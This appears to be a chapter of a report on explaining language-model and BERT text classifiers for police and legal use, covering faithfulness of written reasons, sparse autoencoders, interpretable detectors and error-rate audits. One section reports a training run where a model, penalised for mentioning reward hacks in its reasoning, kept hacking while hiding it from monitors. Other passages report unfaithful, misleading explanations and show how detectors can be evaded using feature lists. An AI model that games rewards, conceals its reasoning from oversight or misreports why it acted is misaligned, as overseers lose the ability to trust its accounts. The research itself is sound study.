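Even when a model writes its reason before the label, the reason may not determine the label, because the model can still use the message itself. An expert can test this by changing the reason, keeping the message the same and computing the label again. If the new reason doesn't support the label but the label stays the same, the label didn't depend on the reason.

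Training does little to make the reasons a language model writes for its classifications match how it produced them. Developers first train the model to predict text people have written, then reward it for answers that raters or automatic checks prefer. They don't normally compare a written reason with the computation behind the label in either step.

### Reasons that contradict their labels

*Comparing BERT Sentence-Pair Classification and Few-Shot LLM Prompting* (Adam, Maier and Kogler, 2026) used a prompted classifier, much as a police force or law firm might, to find sentences in Austrian newspapers that presented climate change as a threat and others that presented solutions. The prompts for Meta's Llama 4 Maverick contained the human annotators' coding rules, four positive and four negative examples, and the full article. For each sentence, the model had to write a reason of one to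 three sentences, then a label, then a numerical confidence score.

Adam and colleagues report that the model's reason contradicted the label right after it in "a fair number of cases", but they give no count. They also found that the model used opposite reasoning for similar sentences. It labelled one sentence neutral because the sentence merely added context to a threat or solution, and labelled another positive because it added such context. Either reason would look acceptable to a reader who saw only that one.

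The model's confidence scores were no better, averaging more than 0.93 for both tasks even though it misclassified about 21% of the sentences in one task and 23% in the other. Adam and colleagues tried every confidence threshold from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.05, and none improved the results over accepting all the labels.

A German version of BERT, fine-tuned on several thousand labelled sentences, gave no reasons but was more accurate than the model that gave them, with an F1 score of 0.83 against 0.78. Where the two disagreed, BERT was right about twice as often. The comparison may somewhat overstate BERT's advantage, because sentences from the same article could appear in both its training and test data.

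### Predicting a model's next answer

A reason that contradicts its label is easy to spot, but most reasons agree with their labels, and it is harder to tell whether those are faithful. In *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026) proposed a test based on prediction. If an explanation shows what a model's answer depends on, reading it should help someone predict the model's answer to a similar question.

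The researchers turned the records in seven public datasets into short descriptions. One dataset covered whether a patient had heart disease, another whether an employee would soon leave, and a third contained moral dilemmas about a car that must hit one of two groups. A model answered a question and explained its answer. The researchers then picked a similar question. In the six datasets other than the moral dilemmas, this question used a real record that differed from the first in at most two features, such as age and type of chest pain. A second language model, the predictor, guessed the first model's answer to the new question, once without seeing the explanation and once with it. The experiment covered 18 models from five families, five predictors and 7,000 pairs of questions.

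The researchers' measure is called normalized simulatability gain, or NSG:

NSG = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

If the predictors are right 70% of the time without explanations and 79% with them, the NSG is 0.09 / 0.30 = 0.30. Wrong guesses fall from 30 to 21 out of 100. The explanations might have produced this net reduction of nine by correcting twelve guesses and spoiling three. An NSG of 1 would mean that predictors were always right with the explanations, and a negative NSG would mean that they did better without them.

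All 18 models had a positive NSG, from 11.0% for the smallest version of Qwen 3 to 36.5% for a small version of Google's Gemma 3. For OpenAI's GPT-5.2, predictors' accuracy rose from 72.5% to 82.1%, an NSG of 34.7%. Larger Qwen models scored higher, but the commercial models showed no clear trend, and letting models reason for longer helped little. Predictors did better with the Qwen models' short explanations for the user than with their full chains of thought, which were over five times as long.

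This is evidence that self-explanations carry information, but that information may not come from inside the model. Any sensible explanation of the answer might help a predictor. To test this, Mayne and colleagues replaced each explanation with one written by a model from a different family that had given the same answer. The table shows the NSG for the three strongest models of each family.

| Family of the model being predicted | Its own explanations | Other models' explanations |
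|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 | 34.2% | 31.2% |
| Gemma 3 | 35.0% | 33.2% |
| GPT-5 | 35.9% | 31.7% |
| Claude 4.5 | 30.2% | 28.0% |
| Gemini 3 | 32.9% | 30.2% |

In every model family, a model's own explanations were better than an outside model's, even when the outside model was stronger overall. The Gemma models had the smallest advantage, but they write no hidden reasoning that they could copy from, so their advantage suggests some access to their own workings. Mayne and colleagues emphasize the advantage of self-explanations, but the outside models' results deserve as much attention from a court. Those models had no access to the computation they were explaining, yet their explanations produced between 88% and 95% of the gain from self-explanations. Self-explanations were therefore useful mostly because they gave a reasonable account of why anyone would give that answer.

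Part of the gain also came from reducing the predictors' tendency to predict changes that did not occur. When the model's answer stayed the same, predictors without an explanation wrongly predicted a change in 17% to 39% of cases, and those with one did so in 12% to 20%. The two strongest predictors, which made this error less often, improved by only about 5 percentage points, compared with 11 or 12 for the others.

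### Misleading explanations

Mayne and colleagues call an explanation highly misleading when all five predictors read it and guessed wrong. Among the ten models for which they list a rate, the share of such explanations ranged from 5.8% for Gemini 3 Flash to 15.1% for the smallest Qwen model, with GPT-5.2 at 7.7%. The measure doesn't require that the predictors would have been right without the explanation, so it may overstate the harm the explanations did.

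In one of the moral dilemmas, for example, GPT-5.2 had to choose between driving straight on, which would kill four men, and swerving, which would kill four women. It drove on and explained that with equal numbers it would follow a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and the women, the model swerved into the men. Swerving violated its stated principle, and only the sex of the victims had changed.

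Such an explanation would be alarming in a police file, because it replaces an unacceptable reason with a respectable one. But when the models predicted incomes, their explanations were most often misleading about education and occupation, which are relevant to the task. A change in race, sex or age did not make a misleading explanation more likely. Mayne and colleagues conclude that the models mostly struggled to describe how they used the relevant features, rather than hiding social bias.

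Randomness in the models' answers explains only some of the errors. For the 32-billion-parameter Qwen model, a predictor that always knew the most likely answer would have reached an NSG of 77.8%, but the actual NSG was 35.6%.

These results apply mainly to tidy records with a dozen or so features written out as sentences. A chat message or contract has no fixed list of features, and nobody has run the experiment on legal documents. The averages also hide large differences between topics. NSG was 42.8% for diabetes but 6.0% for the moral dilemmas, where Gemma's 12-billion-weight version scored −30.4%. In a smaller test on questions written to expose social stereotypes, which did not come from tables, two models scored 9.4% and 2.9%. It is impossible to tell from that test whether the free text or the sensitive subject caused the drop. Either would be a concern for classifying threats, which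 are free text on a sensitive subject.

### Naming the change that would flip the answer

An officer might ask, more precisely, what edit to the text would have made the model answer "no". The previous section described programs that search for such an edit by trial and error. A language model can also propose one directly, which is easy to check by classifying the edited text in a fresh session.

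Mayne, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries*, asked seven models to do this. To know the right answers, they built three small datasets containing every possible combination of a few features. One had 1,920 imaginary people, covering 80 ages and 24 levels of education, and the model had to predict whether each earned more than $50,000. The others concerned house prices and heart disease. Since each model classified every record, the researchers had a complete map of its answers and could find the nearest record with the opposite one. They measured how far a proposed edit overshot as

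excess distance = distance to the proposed record − distance to the nearest record with the other answer

where 1 is the distance between opposite extremes of the dataset.

When the prompt asked only for a change that would flip the answer, the edits nearly always worked but were far larger than necessary. The models made the smallest possible edit only 2.9% of the time. OpenAI's o3 succeeded every time on all three datasets, with an average excess distance of 0.16 for income, 0.42 for house prices and 0.50 for heart disease. To make a house expensive, it chose the largest house in the dataset in 46% of cases, with 10,000 square feet and the maximum number of bedrooms, bathrooms and floors. Such an edit shows that the model would call a mansion expensive, but not why it classified an ordinary house as it did.

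When the prompt then asked for the smallest change that would flip the answer, the edits were often too small. On the income data, the share that flipped the answer fell from 97% to 36%. On average, the models found the smallest successful edit in 14.9% of cases, and no model did so in more than 32% of cases on any dataset. A person who relied on these explanations would mostly have been told that a change flips the answer when it doesn't.

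The models seemed to fail because they did not try to predict their own answers. In 30 reasoning texts, a version of DeepSeek-R1 compared distances correctly but wrote about the classifier as though it were another system. Explicit instructions to predict its own answers raised its success rate only from 21.4% to 23.3%. Mayne and colleagues point out that training never rewards a model for predicting what it would answer in a separate session. The researchers also ruled out two other explanations. The models' answers were not too erratic, because 91% of one model's failed edits still failed under all 50 rewordings of the question. The arithmetic was not too hard either, at least for the reasoning models, which picked the closest of four records at least 98% of the time.

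*An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (September 2026) reports a similar test on ordinary text. Ten open models with 1 to 72 billion weights classified film reviews and judged whether one sentence follows from another. Each model then edited the text to change its own answer and classified the edited version without seeing the original. On film reviews, averaged over three prompting methods, the smallest Llama model's edits changed its answer 4% of the time, and the largest Llama model's edits did so 89% of the time. Each doubling in size added about 12 percentage points.

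A large model can usually name a change that would alter its classification, at least in texts where swapping "dull" for "engaging" is enough. The study measured how much of the original text survived, but it could not check whether a smaller edit would have worked, because there is no complete map of all possible film reviews.

In one prompting method, which resembles what an officer would naturally do, the model first listed words as the causes of its label and then edited only those words. These edits were usually smaller and overlapped more with the words that human readers had marked as evidence. But for the largest Qwen model, the share of film reviews in which the answer flipped fell from 94% with the basic prompt to 83%. Asking for the reasons first made the explanations look better to people but did not make them a more reliable guide to the model.

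These results are compatible with the positive findings on prediction. A reason can correctly name a factor, such as age, and the direction of its effect without showing how much the factor would have to change to alter the answer. The predictors were right about four times in five with reasons of this kind. But such reasons help least with borderline messages, which are often the subject of the argument in a contested case.

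### Penalising the written reasoning

An incident at Google suggests that a vendor's efforts to train a model to write acceptable reasons can backfire. The company's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) describes a small training run, not part of any released model, in which a penalty for reward hacking also applied to the model's written reasoning. A reward hack earns a high grade by exploiting a flaw in the grading, for example by passing a program's tests without solving the problem. Cheng (2026) quotes the figures in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*.

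During training, words associated with hacking became 61% rarer in the reasoning, so anyone monitoring only the text would have seen a large improvement. But features of the solutions associated with hacking became 26% more common, and the share of hacks that the model carried out without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. In a comparable run where the training procedure no longer had access to the reasoning, the model kept mentioning hacks about as often as before, which suggests that the penalty caused the change.

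This was one small run on a different kind of task, and the model still mentioned most of its hacks at the end. But the same thing could happen in a classifier. If a vendor penalised every reason that mentioned a suspect's ethnicity, the model could learn to leave ethnicity out of its reasons while its labels still depended on it. The name-swapping test in the previous section would catch this because it compares only the labels.

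### A written reason in a case file

Suppose a tool flags "He goes to sleep tonight" and writes: "The sender used 'sleep' for a killing on 3 April, and the victim's address appears two messages earlier." An officer can use this reason as a tip about where to look, and check both claims in the chat. If they are true, the messages are good grounds for a warning, even if the network arrived at its label in some other way. If there is no such message on 3 April, the officer has found an error without needing to know anything about neural networks.

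The same sentence is weak evidence that the tool flagged the message *because of* the earlier use of "sleep". To support that claim, an expert would remove the message of 3 April, run the same version of the tool again and see whether the label changes. If a reason correctly predicts the results of several such tests, it deserves some trust for similar messages. An untested reason shouldn't be used to show that the tool ignored a suspect's name or background, since the example of the swerving car shows how easily a neutral principle can replace the real difference in a written reason.

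Some reasons are hard to check even as claims about the text. An officer who reads "The tone is menacing" has no specific passage to look up. When lawyers use prompted classifiers to review documents, a reason such as "contains nothing about the merger" is precise, but someone has to read the whole document to verify it, which the classifier was meant to make unnecessary.

The file should also show when the model wrote the reason. If a prosecutor asks the tool months later why it flagged a message, it generates a new text, possibly with a newer version of the model and without the surrounding chat. That text may be plausible and even correct about the message, but it is not a record of the original classification. An investigator who wants the reason to be testable has to save it when the message is classified, together with the full prompt, the model version, the settings for picking tokens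 and whether the label or the reason came first.

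## Reading internal features and building classifiers that can be read

Sparse autoencoders are meant to split a language model's internal activity into parts that a person can name, whereas a written reason is part of the model's output. Some researchers build classifiers from such parts, so that the parts used to compute a score also explain it.

### How a sparse autoencoder works

Kerrigan, Barr and Bertini (2026), in *Exploring Text Classification Models with Sparse Autoencoders*, studied a version of BERT that sorts news articles into four topics. They ran many articles through the classifier, collected the vector of 768 numbers that one layer produces for each token, and trained a second, smaller network to reproduce these vectors. This network has a single hidden layer of 6,144 units, called features, but only 8 of them may be active for any one token. It can reproduce the vectors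 well only if its features match patterns that recur in many articles.

The standard version has two steps and a loss:

f = max(0, W · x + b)

x̂ = D · f + c

loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ · Σ_j f_j

Here *x* is the token's vector, *f* is the list of feature activations and *x̂* is the reconstruction. Training adjusts *W*, *b*, *D* and *c*. The first part of the loss penalises a poor reconstruction, and the second penalises having many active features. Kerrigan and colleagues leave out the second part and keep only the eight largest activations.

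In the earlier example, two neurons represent three concepts: killing as (1, 0), football as (−0.5, 0.87) and cooking as (−0.5, −0.87). Suppose an autoencoder has three features, and each multiplies a message's vector by one of these directions and sets negative results to zero. For a message about killing, the products are 1, −0.5 and −0.5, so only the killing feature is active. The features separate the three topics, although the first neuron reacted to all of them. A message about both killing and football has the vector (0.5, 0.87), which activates those two features at 0.5 each. The autoencoder identifies the right concepts, but its reconstruction is only half as strong as the original vector. Real autoencoders also lose part of the activity, and the classifier may rely on that part.

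### How features get their labels

Features have no names at first, and there are too many for people to inspect. In *Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders*, Dugan, McDougall and colleagues (2026) used a language model to label them. For each feature, they picked ten documents in which its activity ranged from none to very strong. They cut each document to a short passage around the token with the strongest activity and highlighted the tokens that activated the feature. Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite then wrote a description of at most 20 words.

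To score the description, the researchers gave the same language model the description and 50 documents, and asked it to guess how strongly each document would activate the feature. The score is the rank correlation between these guesses and the true activations. It is 1 if the description predicts the order perfectly and around 0 if the description is useless.

A label can get a high score and still be imprecise. Dugan and colleagues give the example of a feature that responds to "Tom" only after "Hello". If "Tom" appears nowhere else in the data, the label "the word Tom" gets a perfect score, although it is too broad. In an informal check, they had language models turn some of the labels into search patterns. About half of the labels matched their features almost exactly, and the rest were too broad to varying degrees. In police work, a feature labelled "talk of killing" might respond only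 to one gang's way of talking about it, and the score would not reveal this if all the labelled threats came from that gang.

### What features add to word scores

Features can help show whether the network connects "sleep" with killing or only with the threat label, which an attribution does not show. If the same feature is active for "goes to sleep" and "pop off" in threats, but not for messages about bedtime, the network probably represents something like killing.

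Features can also reveal problems that nobody suspected. For each feature, Kerrigan and colleagues calculate how often the classifier mistakes, say, a science article for a business one among the articles that activate it. They then rank the features by this error rate. A police force could rank features by false alarms in the same way, and might find a high-ranking one that responds to a nickname. The ranking shows only a correlation, so an expert would then have to edit the nickname in the messages to test whether it causes the false alarms.

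Five doctoral students who tried the tool found the rankings helpful but had doubts about the features. Some features had no clear meaning. Others stopped responding when a student copied an example passage into the test box, which can happen when a feature depends on words outside the passage.

### Features that miss what they seem to detect

People usually judge a feature by the texts that activate it, but those texts can't show which others it misses. To measure such misses, Tian, Tian and Hu (2025, *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*) gave a language model 15 passages that activated a feature, had the model write ten similar ones, and counted how many of the new passages also activated the feature.

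Tian and colleagues tested 2,061 features of Google's small language model Gemma 2 on new passages meant to resemble each feature's real examples. Most did well, but of the 1,347 features with the best label scores, 82 responded to at most half of the new passages, and 23 to at most a fifth. The quality of the passages does not explain these failures. Human raters found 79% of the passages that failed to activate a feature indistinguishable from its real examples, compared with 83% of those that did activate it. Larger autoencoders had less sensitive features on average. The researchers had to leave out most of the features they sampled, including all the rare ones, so their results may not hold for features that respond to something as unusual as a coded threat.

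One known cause is absorption. Training penalises using two features where one is enough, so a mathematics feature may stay inactive on a text about algebra because a more specific algebra feature is active instead. Similarly, a general threat feature could be inactive for "He goes to sleep tonight" because another feature covers euphemisms. An expert could correctly testify that the threat feature was inactive, but it would be wrong to conclude that the network had not treated the message as a threat.

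### Does the classifier use the feature?

*Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 138 studies and concluded that different kinds of success need different evidence. A feature can have an accurate label, or help to predict a category, without playing any part in the network's own computation.

Label scores alone are weak evidence that the network has learned a concept at all. Lamsiyah and colleagues describe experiments in which features from networks with random weights scored about the same as features from trained networks. Results also depend on settings such as how many features an autoencoder can use at a time, and nobody knows the right number for a real classifier. In one artificial test with 128 known components, a common type of autoencoder recovered 98.4% of them when it could use 20 features at a time, but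 only 23.4% when it could use 50.

An expert can test a feature by changing its activation inside the network and recording the new score. If the expert replaces the whole vector with the autoencoder's reconstruction, the score also changes because of what the reconstruction leaves out. It is better to change only the part that belongs to the feature:

x′ = x + D · (f′ − f)

Here *f′* is the list of activations after the change. The result still needs careful interpretation, because such an edit can change the answer through a route the network had not used before, as in a case Lamsiyah and colleagues describe. Removing a feature the network does use may also change nothing, as with redundant words.

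*Unveiling Decision-Making in LLMs for Text Classification* (Le Bail, Dentan et al., 2025) presents an autoencoder for fine-tuned classifiers that needs only 10,000 to 100,000 example sentences. The paper measures the effect of removing a feature both across all texts and across only the texts that activate it. If a feature is active in 1% of messages and removing it changes the classification of 40% of those, it affects only 0.4% of all messages but may be decisive in a disputed one. The autoencoder's features were easier to interpret than those of the other methods tested, but had the second-largest effect on the classification. The paper describes this as a trade-off, and it suggests that the features with the clearest names are not always the ones that affect the classification most.

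### An AI-text detector built from labelled features

Schools, scientific conferences and employers use detectors of AI-written text, and a wrong result can lead to an accusation of cheating. Dugan and colleagues tried to make such a detector readable. They first fine-tuned Gemma 2 on about 610,000 texts, some by people and the rest by 41 language models. They then trained autoencoders with 16,384 features each at four layers of this detector. For every text, they recorded the highest activation of each feature on any token. They discarded features whose labels scored below 0.7 and fitted a logistic regression to the rest:

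z = b + Σ_j w_j · f_j

This is the word-count classifier from earlier in the report, with labelled features in place of words. Training included a penalty that set most of the coefficients *w_j* to zero. About 42 of the remaining features were active in a typical text.

The researchers built two more versions from Gemma's internal activity before any fine-tuning. One used Google's ready-made autoencoders, and the other used the same autoencoders after adapting them to the texts in the detection task. They compared all three versions with the neural detector and with a stylometric classifier, which is a logistic regression on more than 930 properties of style, such as punctuation and parts of speech.

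The table shows F1 scores. The last three columns are for test sets that differ from the training data.

| Classifier | Familiar texts | COLING devtest | COLING test | RAID |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neural detector | 0.980 | 0.868 | 0.752 | 0.893 |
| Stylometric classifier | 0.779 | 0.731 | 0.720 | 0.735 |
| Labelled features of the neural detector | 0.968 | 0.848 | 0.754 | 0.932 |
| Labelled features of the original Gemma, adapted | 0.910 | 0.942 | 0.922 | 0.917 |
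| Labelled features of the original Gemma, ready-made | 0.894 | 0.886 | 0.809 | 0.898 |

The stylometric classifier did worst on every set. The version built from the neural detector's features performed much like the detector, and both did poorly on the COLING test set. The adapted version built from the original Gemma did worse than the neural detector on familiar texts but better on all three unfamiliar sets.

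F1 scores don't measure how well a detector performs when false accusations have to be rare. When each detector is allowed to wrongly flag 5% of human texts, the neural detector finds 74.9% of the AI texts in RAID. The version built from its features finds only 64.5%, despite its higher F1 score. The adapted version finds 84.4% and the stylometric classifier 43.6%. Dugan and colleagues caution that the training and test sets share sources such as Wikipedia, so texts from a new source could be harder to classify.

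The labels were most useful on a second task, detecting AI-written peer reviews of scientific papers. All the trained classifiers were almost perfect, which made the researchers suspicious. The labels showed that the classifiers had found a feature that responded to double colons after bold headings, which appeared in 54,293 reviews by GPT-4o but only 11 by people. Another feature responded to "see" used to direct readers elsewhere, which appeared in 42,744 human reviews and 755 by GPT-4o or Llama.

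It isn't obvious whether the double colons are a shortcut. If GPT-4o nearly always writes them, they are good evidence, at least until the next version of the model. But a person who used the same layout could be accused because of it. Dugan and colleagues want people to judge each feature separately, which the neural detector did not allow. The shortcuts are clearer on general texts, where the version with ready-made autoencoders relied heavily on web-page code and standard software licences, which have more to do with a text's source than with its author.

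### Explaining a detector or replacing it

The method of Dugan and colleagues produces a new classifier, although they describe it as converting a neural detector into a readable one. The new classifier, a logistic regression, has its own coefficients, leaves out every feature with a poor label, and can give a text a different score from the neural detector's. If a university had accused a student based on the neural detector's score, a list of features from the logistic regression would explain a score that the university never used.

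The version built from the detector's own features could suggest what the detector relies on. Its similar accuracy doesn't prove that the two classify texts on the same grounds, as the 100 BERT models with nearly identical accuracy showed. An expert would have to check that both give the disputed text the same result, then change the feature inside the neural detector and see whether the detector's score changes as expected. The adapted version can't explain the neural detector, because the two must disagree about many texts, given F1 scores of 0.922 and 0.752 on the same test set.

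Even for the new classifiers, the labels are an imperfect guide. Setting a feature to zero changes *z* by exactly that feature's contribution, but a person who reads the label will expect removing what it describes from the text to change the score. The researchers tested this by having Gemini rewrite texts to remove one labelled feature at a time. For peer reviews, the correlation between a feature's contribution and the actual change in score was 0.69 to 0.81, depending on the version. For general texts it was 0.36 to 0.62, and the score moved in the expected direction for only 60% to 81% of the features. This is partly because Gemini could hardly remove features such as full stops without changing the meaning.

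A readable detector is also easier to evade. When Gemini was told only to make AI-written texts sound more human, at most 8.7% of them passed as human. When it was given a list of the features that had marked each text as AI-written, and up to three attempts, at least 60% passed against every version of the detector but one. Only 22% passed against that version, which was harder to evade because it spread its evidence over about 150 features, though this also made it harder to read.

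### Language models designed to be interpretable

*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* describes Steerling-8B, a language model with 8 billion weights in which named concepts are part of the design. Its developers at Guide Labs used an automatic system to label the training texts with about 33,000 concepts. Just before its final layer, the model has to express its vector *h* as a sum:

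h = k + u + ε

Here *k* combines the directions of named concepts, *u* combines those of about three times as many unnamed concepts that the model learned on its own, and ε is the remainder. Because the final layer is linear, the score for each possible next word is exactly the sum of the contributions from these three parts. If the model answered "yes" when asked whether a message was a threat, an officer could see that the concept "violence" had added, say, 1.2 to the score for "yes", and removing that contribution would lower the score by 1.2.

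The developers set four conditions for an explanation. It must correctly predict the effects of changes similar in kind to those in the training data, its concepts must be part of the model's computation, their names must be accurate, and the concepts must account for a stated share of the output. The design guarantees that the concepts' contributions add up, but the accuracy of the names and the share of the output that the concepts account for have to be measured.

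After the main stages of training, concepts accounted for 87.6% of the output on the developers' measure, but this figure includes concepts without names. The developers tried to remove ε, but the model's performance fell too much. A language model rated how well the named concepts matched the words they promote at 3.77 on a scale from 1 to 5. A concept may also carry information that its name leaves out. The developers give the example of a "sports" concept that also encodes gender. The number next to "sports" would then be correct, but the name would be misleading.

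They do not claim the whole model is transparent. An ordinary transformer computes how active each concept is. An officer who sees that "violence" contributed 1.2 therefore still doesn't know why the network detected violence in "He goes to sleep tonight".

The developers use integrated gradients, with a masked word as the baseline, to find the words responsible. This baseline is better justified for Steerling than for most models, because Steerling learned from texts with randomly masked words. The developers say that the whole path from the mask to the word consists of states the model was trained on. This seems overstated, because a word was either masked or visible in training, while the points along the path are mixtures of the two. The impossibility theorem of Bilodeau and colleagues still applies, because a better baseline doesn't change the properties their proof depends on.

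### Does readability cost accuracy?

The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argued in 2019 that high-stakes decisions should use only models that people can understand directly. A simple explanation that always agreed with a complicated network could replace the network. If the explanation sometimes disagrees, nobody can be sure that it is right about the case in dispute. Many different models often reach the same accuracy, so one of them may well be readable.

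The usual objection to readable models is that they make more mistakes, and a missed threat can lead to a death. How many more depends on the task and on what counts as readable. For the Belgian press articles, the logistic regression on nineteen features made between 1.6 and 3.3 times as many errors as the transformers. On the COLING test set, with 5% false alarms, the stylometric classifier would find 336 of 1,000 AI-written texts and the neural detector 532. For peer reviews, the two were almost equal, with F1 scores of at least 0.994 for the stylometric classifier. So models with fully readable inputs do make more mistakes, but the difference can disappear when the task is easy.

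Dugan and colleagues' adapted version found 892 of the same 1,000 texts. Its readability probably isn't the reason it did so well, so the result supports Rudin's side less than it seems to. Discarding the features with poor labels didn't change its F1 score on that test set, and it lowered the score of the version with ready-made autoencoders from 0.889 to 0.809. A more likely reason is that fine-tuning made the neural detector too dependent on its training texts, while the other versions used the original Gemma. In earlier studies, classifiers built on autoencoder features were no better than ordinary linear classifiers trained on the same internal activity. The adapted version is also less readable than a word-count model. About 100 features are active in a typical text. A network with more than two billion weights computes these features, and a language model wrote their labels.

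Steerling's results are harder to interpret. It averaged 51.6% on seven general benchmarks, compared with 48.2% to 67.3% for six open models of similar size. After training to follow instructions, it averaged 33.6% on six benchmarks, compared with 27.9% to 55.4% for five such models. The developers note that the other models used 2 to 16 times as much computing power, so interpretability alone does not explain the gap. For a fairer comparison, they trained small models with and without the concept layer and found that the layer reduced performance slightly, by an amount that did not grow with model size. None of these tests involved finding threats or sorting legal documents.

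These numbers don't support a general rule in either direction. A police force could train a readable classifier alongside the neural one and compare them on messages from a new investigation. If the readable classifier misses no more threats, there is little reason to use the neural one. If it misses more, the neural one is probably the better choice for producing leads, because an officer reads each flagged message anyway. The case for a readable but less accurate classifier is stronger when the score itself is a reason for a decision about someone.

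### Tracing a result to training examples

A readable classifier can still have learned from wrongly labelled sentences. To find the examples behind a score, one could remove a sentence from the training data, retrain the classifier and see how the score changes. Doing this for tens of thousands of sentences is impractical, so researchers estimate the change with influence functions:

change in score ≈ (1/n) · ∇s · H⁻¹ · ∇L

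Here *n* is the number of training examples, ∇L measures how the error on the removed example changes with each weight, and ∇s measures how the disputed score changes with each weight. The matrix *H* describes the curvature of the average error, which determines how far the weights would move if the example were missing.

For example, suppose a classifier has a single weight θ, which is its score for every sentence containing "sleep". It learns from 40 such sentences, 30 of which officers labelled as threats (1) and 10 as harmless (0). If training minimises the average of ½(θ − label)², θ becomes the average label, 0.75. For a sentence labelled as a threat, ∇L is 0.75 − 1 = −0.25, and both *H* and ∇s are 1. The formula predicts that removing the sentence from the training data will change the score by −0.25/40, or −0.00625. The true change, from 30/40 to 29/39, is −0.0064.

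If ten of the threat labels were wrong, removing all ten sentences would lower the score to 20/30, a change of −0.083. The ten separate estimates add up to only −0.0625, because the formula assumes a small change to the training data and removing a disputed batch of labels can be a large change.

Neural networks add further problems. For a transformer with 110 million weights, *H* has about 12 quadrillion entries, so researchers have to simplify it. The formula also assumes that training has reached a minimum of the error, which large networks usually don't reach. Removing one sentence may also have less effect than changing the random seed.

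*Under the Influence* (2026) points out that the method may also retrieve an example because it shares some other feature with the disputed text, one that tends to occur together with the feature of interest. For example, a labelled threat containing "sleep" might rank high because it uses the same nickname as the disputed text. The study tests influence functions on language models by separating the training texts that have a chosen property from those that don't, so that it can check whether the method finds the right ones.

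Checking the estimates for language models by retraining takes a lot of computation. *Where's the Indirect Evidence?* (2026) reports about 5,700 GPU-hours for such a check, or nearly eight months on a single GPU. Steerling's developers considered influence functions unworkable for their model, so they retrieve training texts that resemble the output instead. They acknowledge that similarity doesn't show that a text caused the output. As with word scores, someone acting in bad faith could pick the method that supports their claim. *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods* (2026) acknowledges this risk.

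Retraining a fine-tuned classifier is often practical. Using different seeds, an expert could train 20 models with a suspect batch of labels and 20 without it in under six hours at Bogaert and colleagues' speed. The expert could then compare the two groups' scores for the disputed message. This needs no influence function, but it requires the training data, which a police force should have if it fine-tuned the classifier itself.

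## Measured error rates as a substitute for explanation

A police force or law firm could also measure how often its classifier is wrong instead of trying to explain it. People plan their day around weather forecasts without knowing meteorology, because the forecasts have a record that anyone can check.

In *The opacity myth*, Morrison, Basu and colleagues (2022) make this case for forensic software, which they develop themselves. In their view, a judge or jury needs to know only whether the system has been validated under conditions sufficiently like those of the case, and whether it worked well enough under them. They add that the usual alternative, an expert's trained judgement, is also opaque and rarely tested. They also deny that machine-learning methods are black boxes to the people who build them. Those people do understand how the calculation works, but not why it produces a particular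 score.

Durán, van der Vloed and colleagues (2024), some of them scientists at the NFI, defend a similar position called computational reliabilism in *From understanding to justifying*. They hold that people are justified in believing a system's output if they have good grounds for thinking the system is reliable, even if nobody can explain the output. But they don't think error rates are enough. They cite a 2016 study that reported about 95% accuracy at telling criminals from other people by their faces. Almost nobody would rely on such a program, because no scientific theory connects facial features with crime. Durán and colleagues therefore want scientific grounds and acceptance by trained practitioners as well as technical tests. The working definition of a reliable algorithm in *Beyond transparency* (2025) likewise requires both that it gives true outputs most of the time and that its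 makers have built and maintained it by sound methods.

A threat classifier meets the scientific condition more easily than the face program, because people do make threats in words. But whether "He goes to sleep tonight" is a threat may depend on facts outside the message.

Critics accept the need for testing but don't think it can replace explanation. *Input Regarding AI and Criminal Justice* (2024), written by researchers in law, statistics and computer science, calls for independent tests and disclosed error rates, but also for keeping black-box models out of criminal investigations. It holds that excluding these models would not reduce performance. Garrett and Rudin's *Interpretable algorithmic forensics* (2023) also disputes the assumption that black-box systems produce more accurate evidence. For text, the comparisons in the previous section were mixed.

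### Recall, precision and elusion

Suppose a company has to search 4,000,000 documents for a lawsuit, and 40,000 of them are relevant. Its classifier flags 60,000 documents and discards the rest. All the numbers are invented.

| | Relevant | Not relevant | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 36,000 | 24,000 | 60,000 |
| Discarded | 4,000 | 3,936,000 | 3,940,000 |
| Total | 40,000 | 3,960,000 | 4,000,000 |

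Recall is the share of the relevant documents that the classifier finds, precision is the share of flagged documents that are relevant, and elusion is the share of discarded documents that are relevant:

recall = 36,000 / 40,000 = 90%

precision = 36,000 / 60,000 = 60%

elusion = 4,000 / 3,940,000 ≈ 0.10%

An elusion of 0.10% is low partly because relevant documents are rare. A classifier that flagged nothing would have an elusion of only 1%.

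In a real lawsuit, nobody knows how many documents are relevant. Lawyers can measure precision by reading all the flagged documents, or estimate it by reading a random sample of them. They must also read a random sample of the discarded documents to estimate elusion, and they need both results to estimate recall.

Suppose they read 3,000 discarded documents and find three relevant ones. The best estimate of elusion is 0.10%, which implies about 3,900 missed documents and a recall of 90%. But three is a small count, and another sample might have contained one or seven. The exact binomial method allows for this by keeping every elusion rate at which finding three or fewer and finding three or more would each have a probability of at least 2.5%. These rates range from 0.021% to 0.292%, which implies about 800 to 11,500 missed documents and a recall of about 98% to 76%. The company can truthfully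 report an elusion of 0.1% even though almost a quarter of the relevant documents may be missing, and the other side can point this out only if the court lets it see the figures.

Even a sample with no relevant documents leaves room for many misses. With 95% confidence, the upper limit on elusion is then

1 − 0.05^(1/3,000) ≈ 0.10%

so the classifier could still have missed about 3,900 documents.

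Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari (2026), in *Finite-Sample Coverage Audits for High-Recall Candidate Generation*, proved that nobody can put a useful limit on what a classifier missed without sampling the documents it discarded. Two collections can have the same flagged documents even if every discarded document is irrelevant in one and relevant in the other. A person who reads only the flagged documents can't tell these collections apart. Police officers who check only high-scoring messages can therefore measure the tool's precision but not its recall, however many years they continue.

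Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari also proved that, to rule out *m* or more misses among *N* discarded documents, an auditor has to read on the order of *N/m* of them, even with a sampling plan that adapts along the way. With a simple random sample and 95% confidence, the number is about 3*N/m*, provided none of the sampled documents is relevant. In the example, a recall of 95% would mean about 1,900 misses, so the lawyers would have to read some 6,200 discarded documents without finding any relevant ones.

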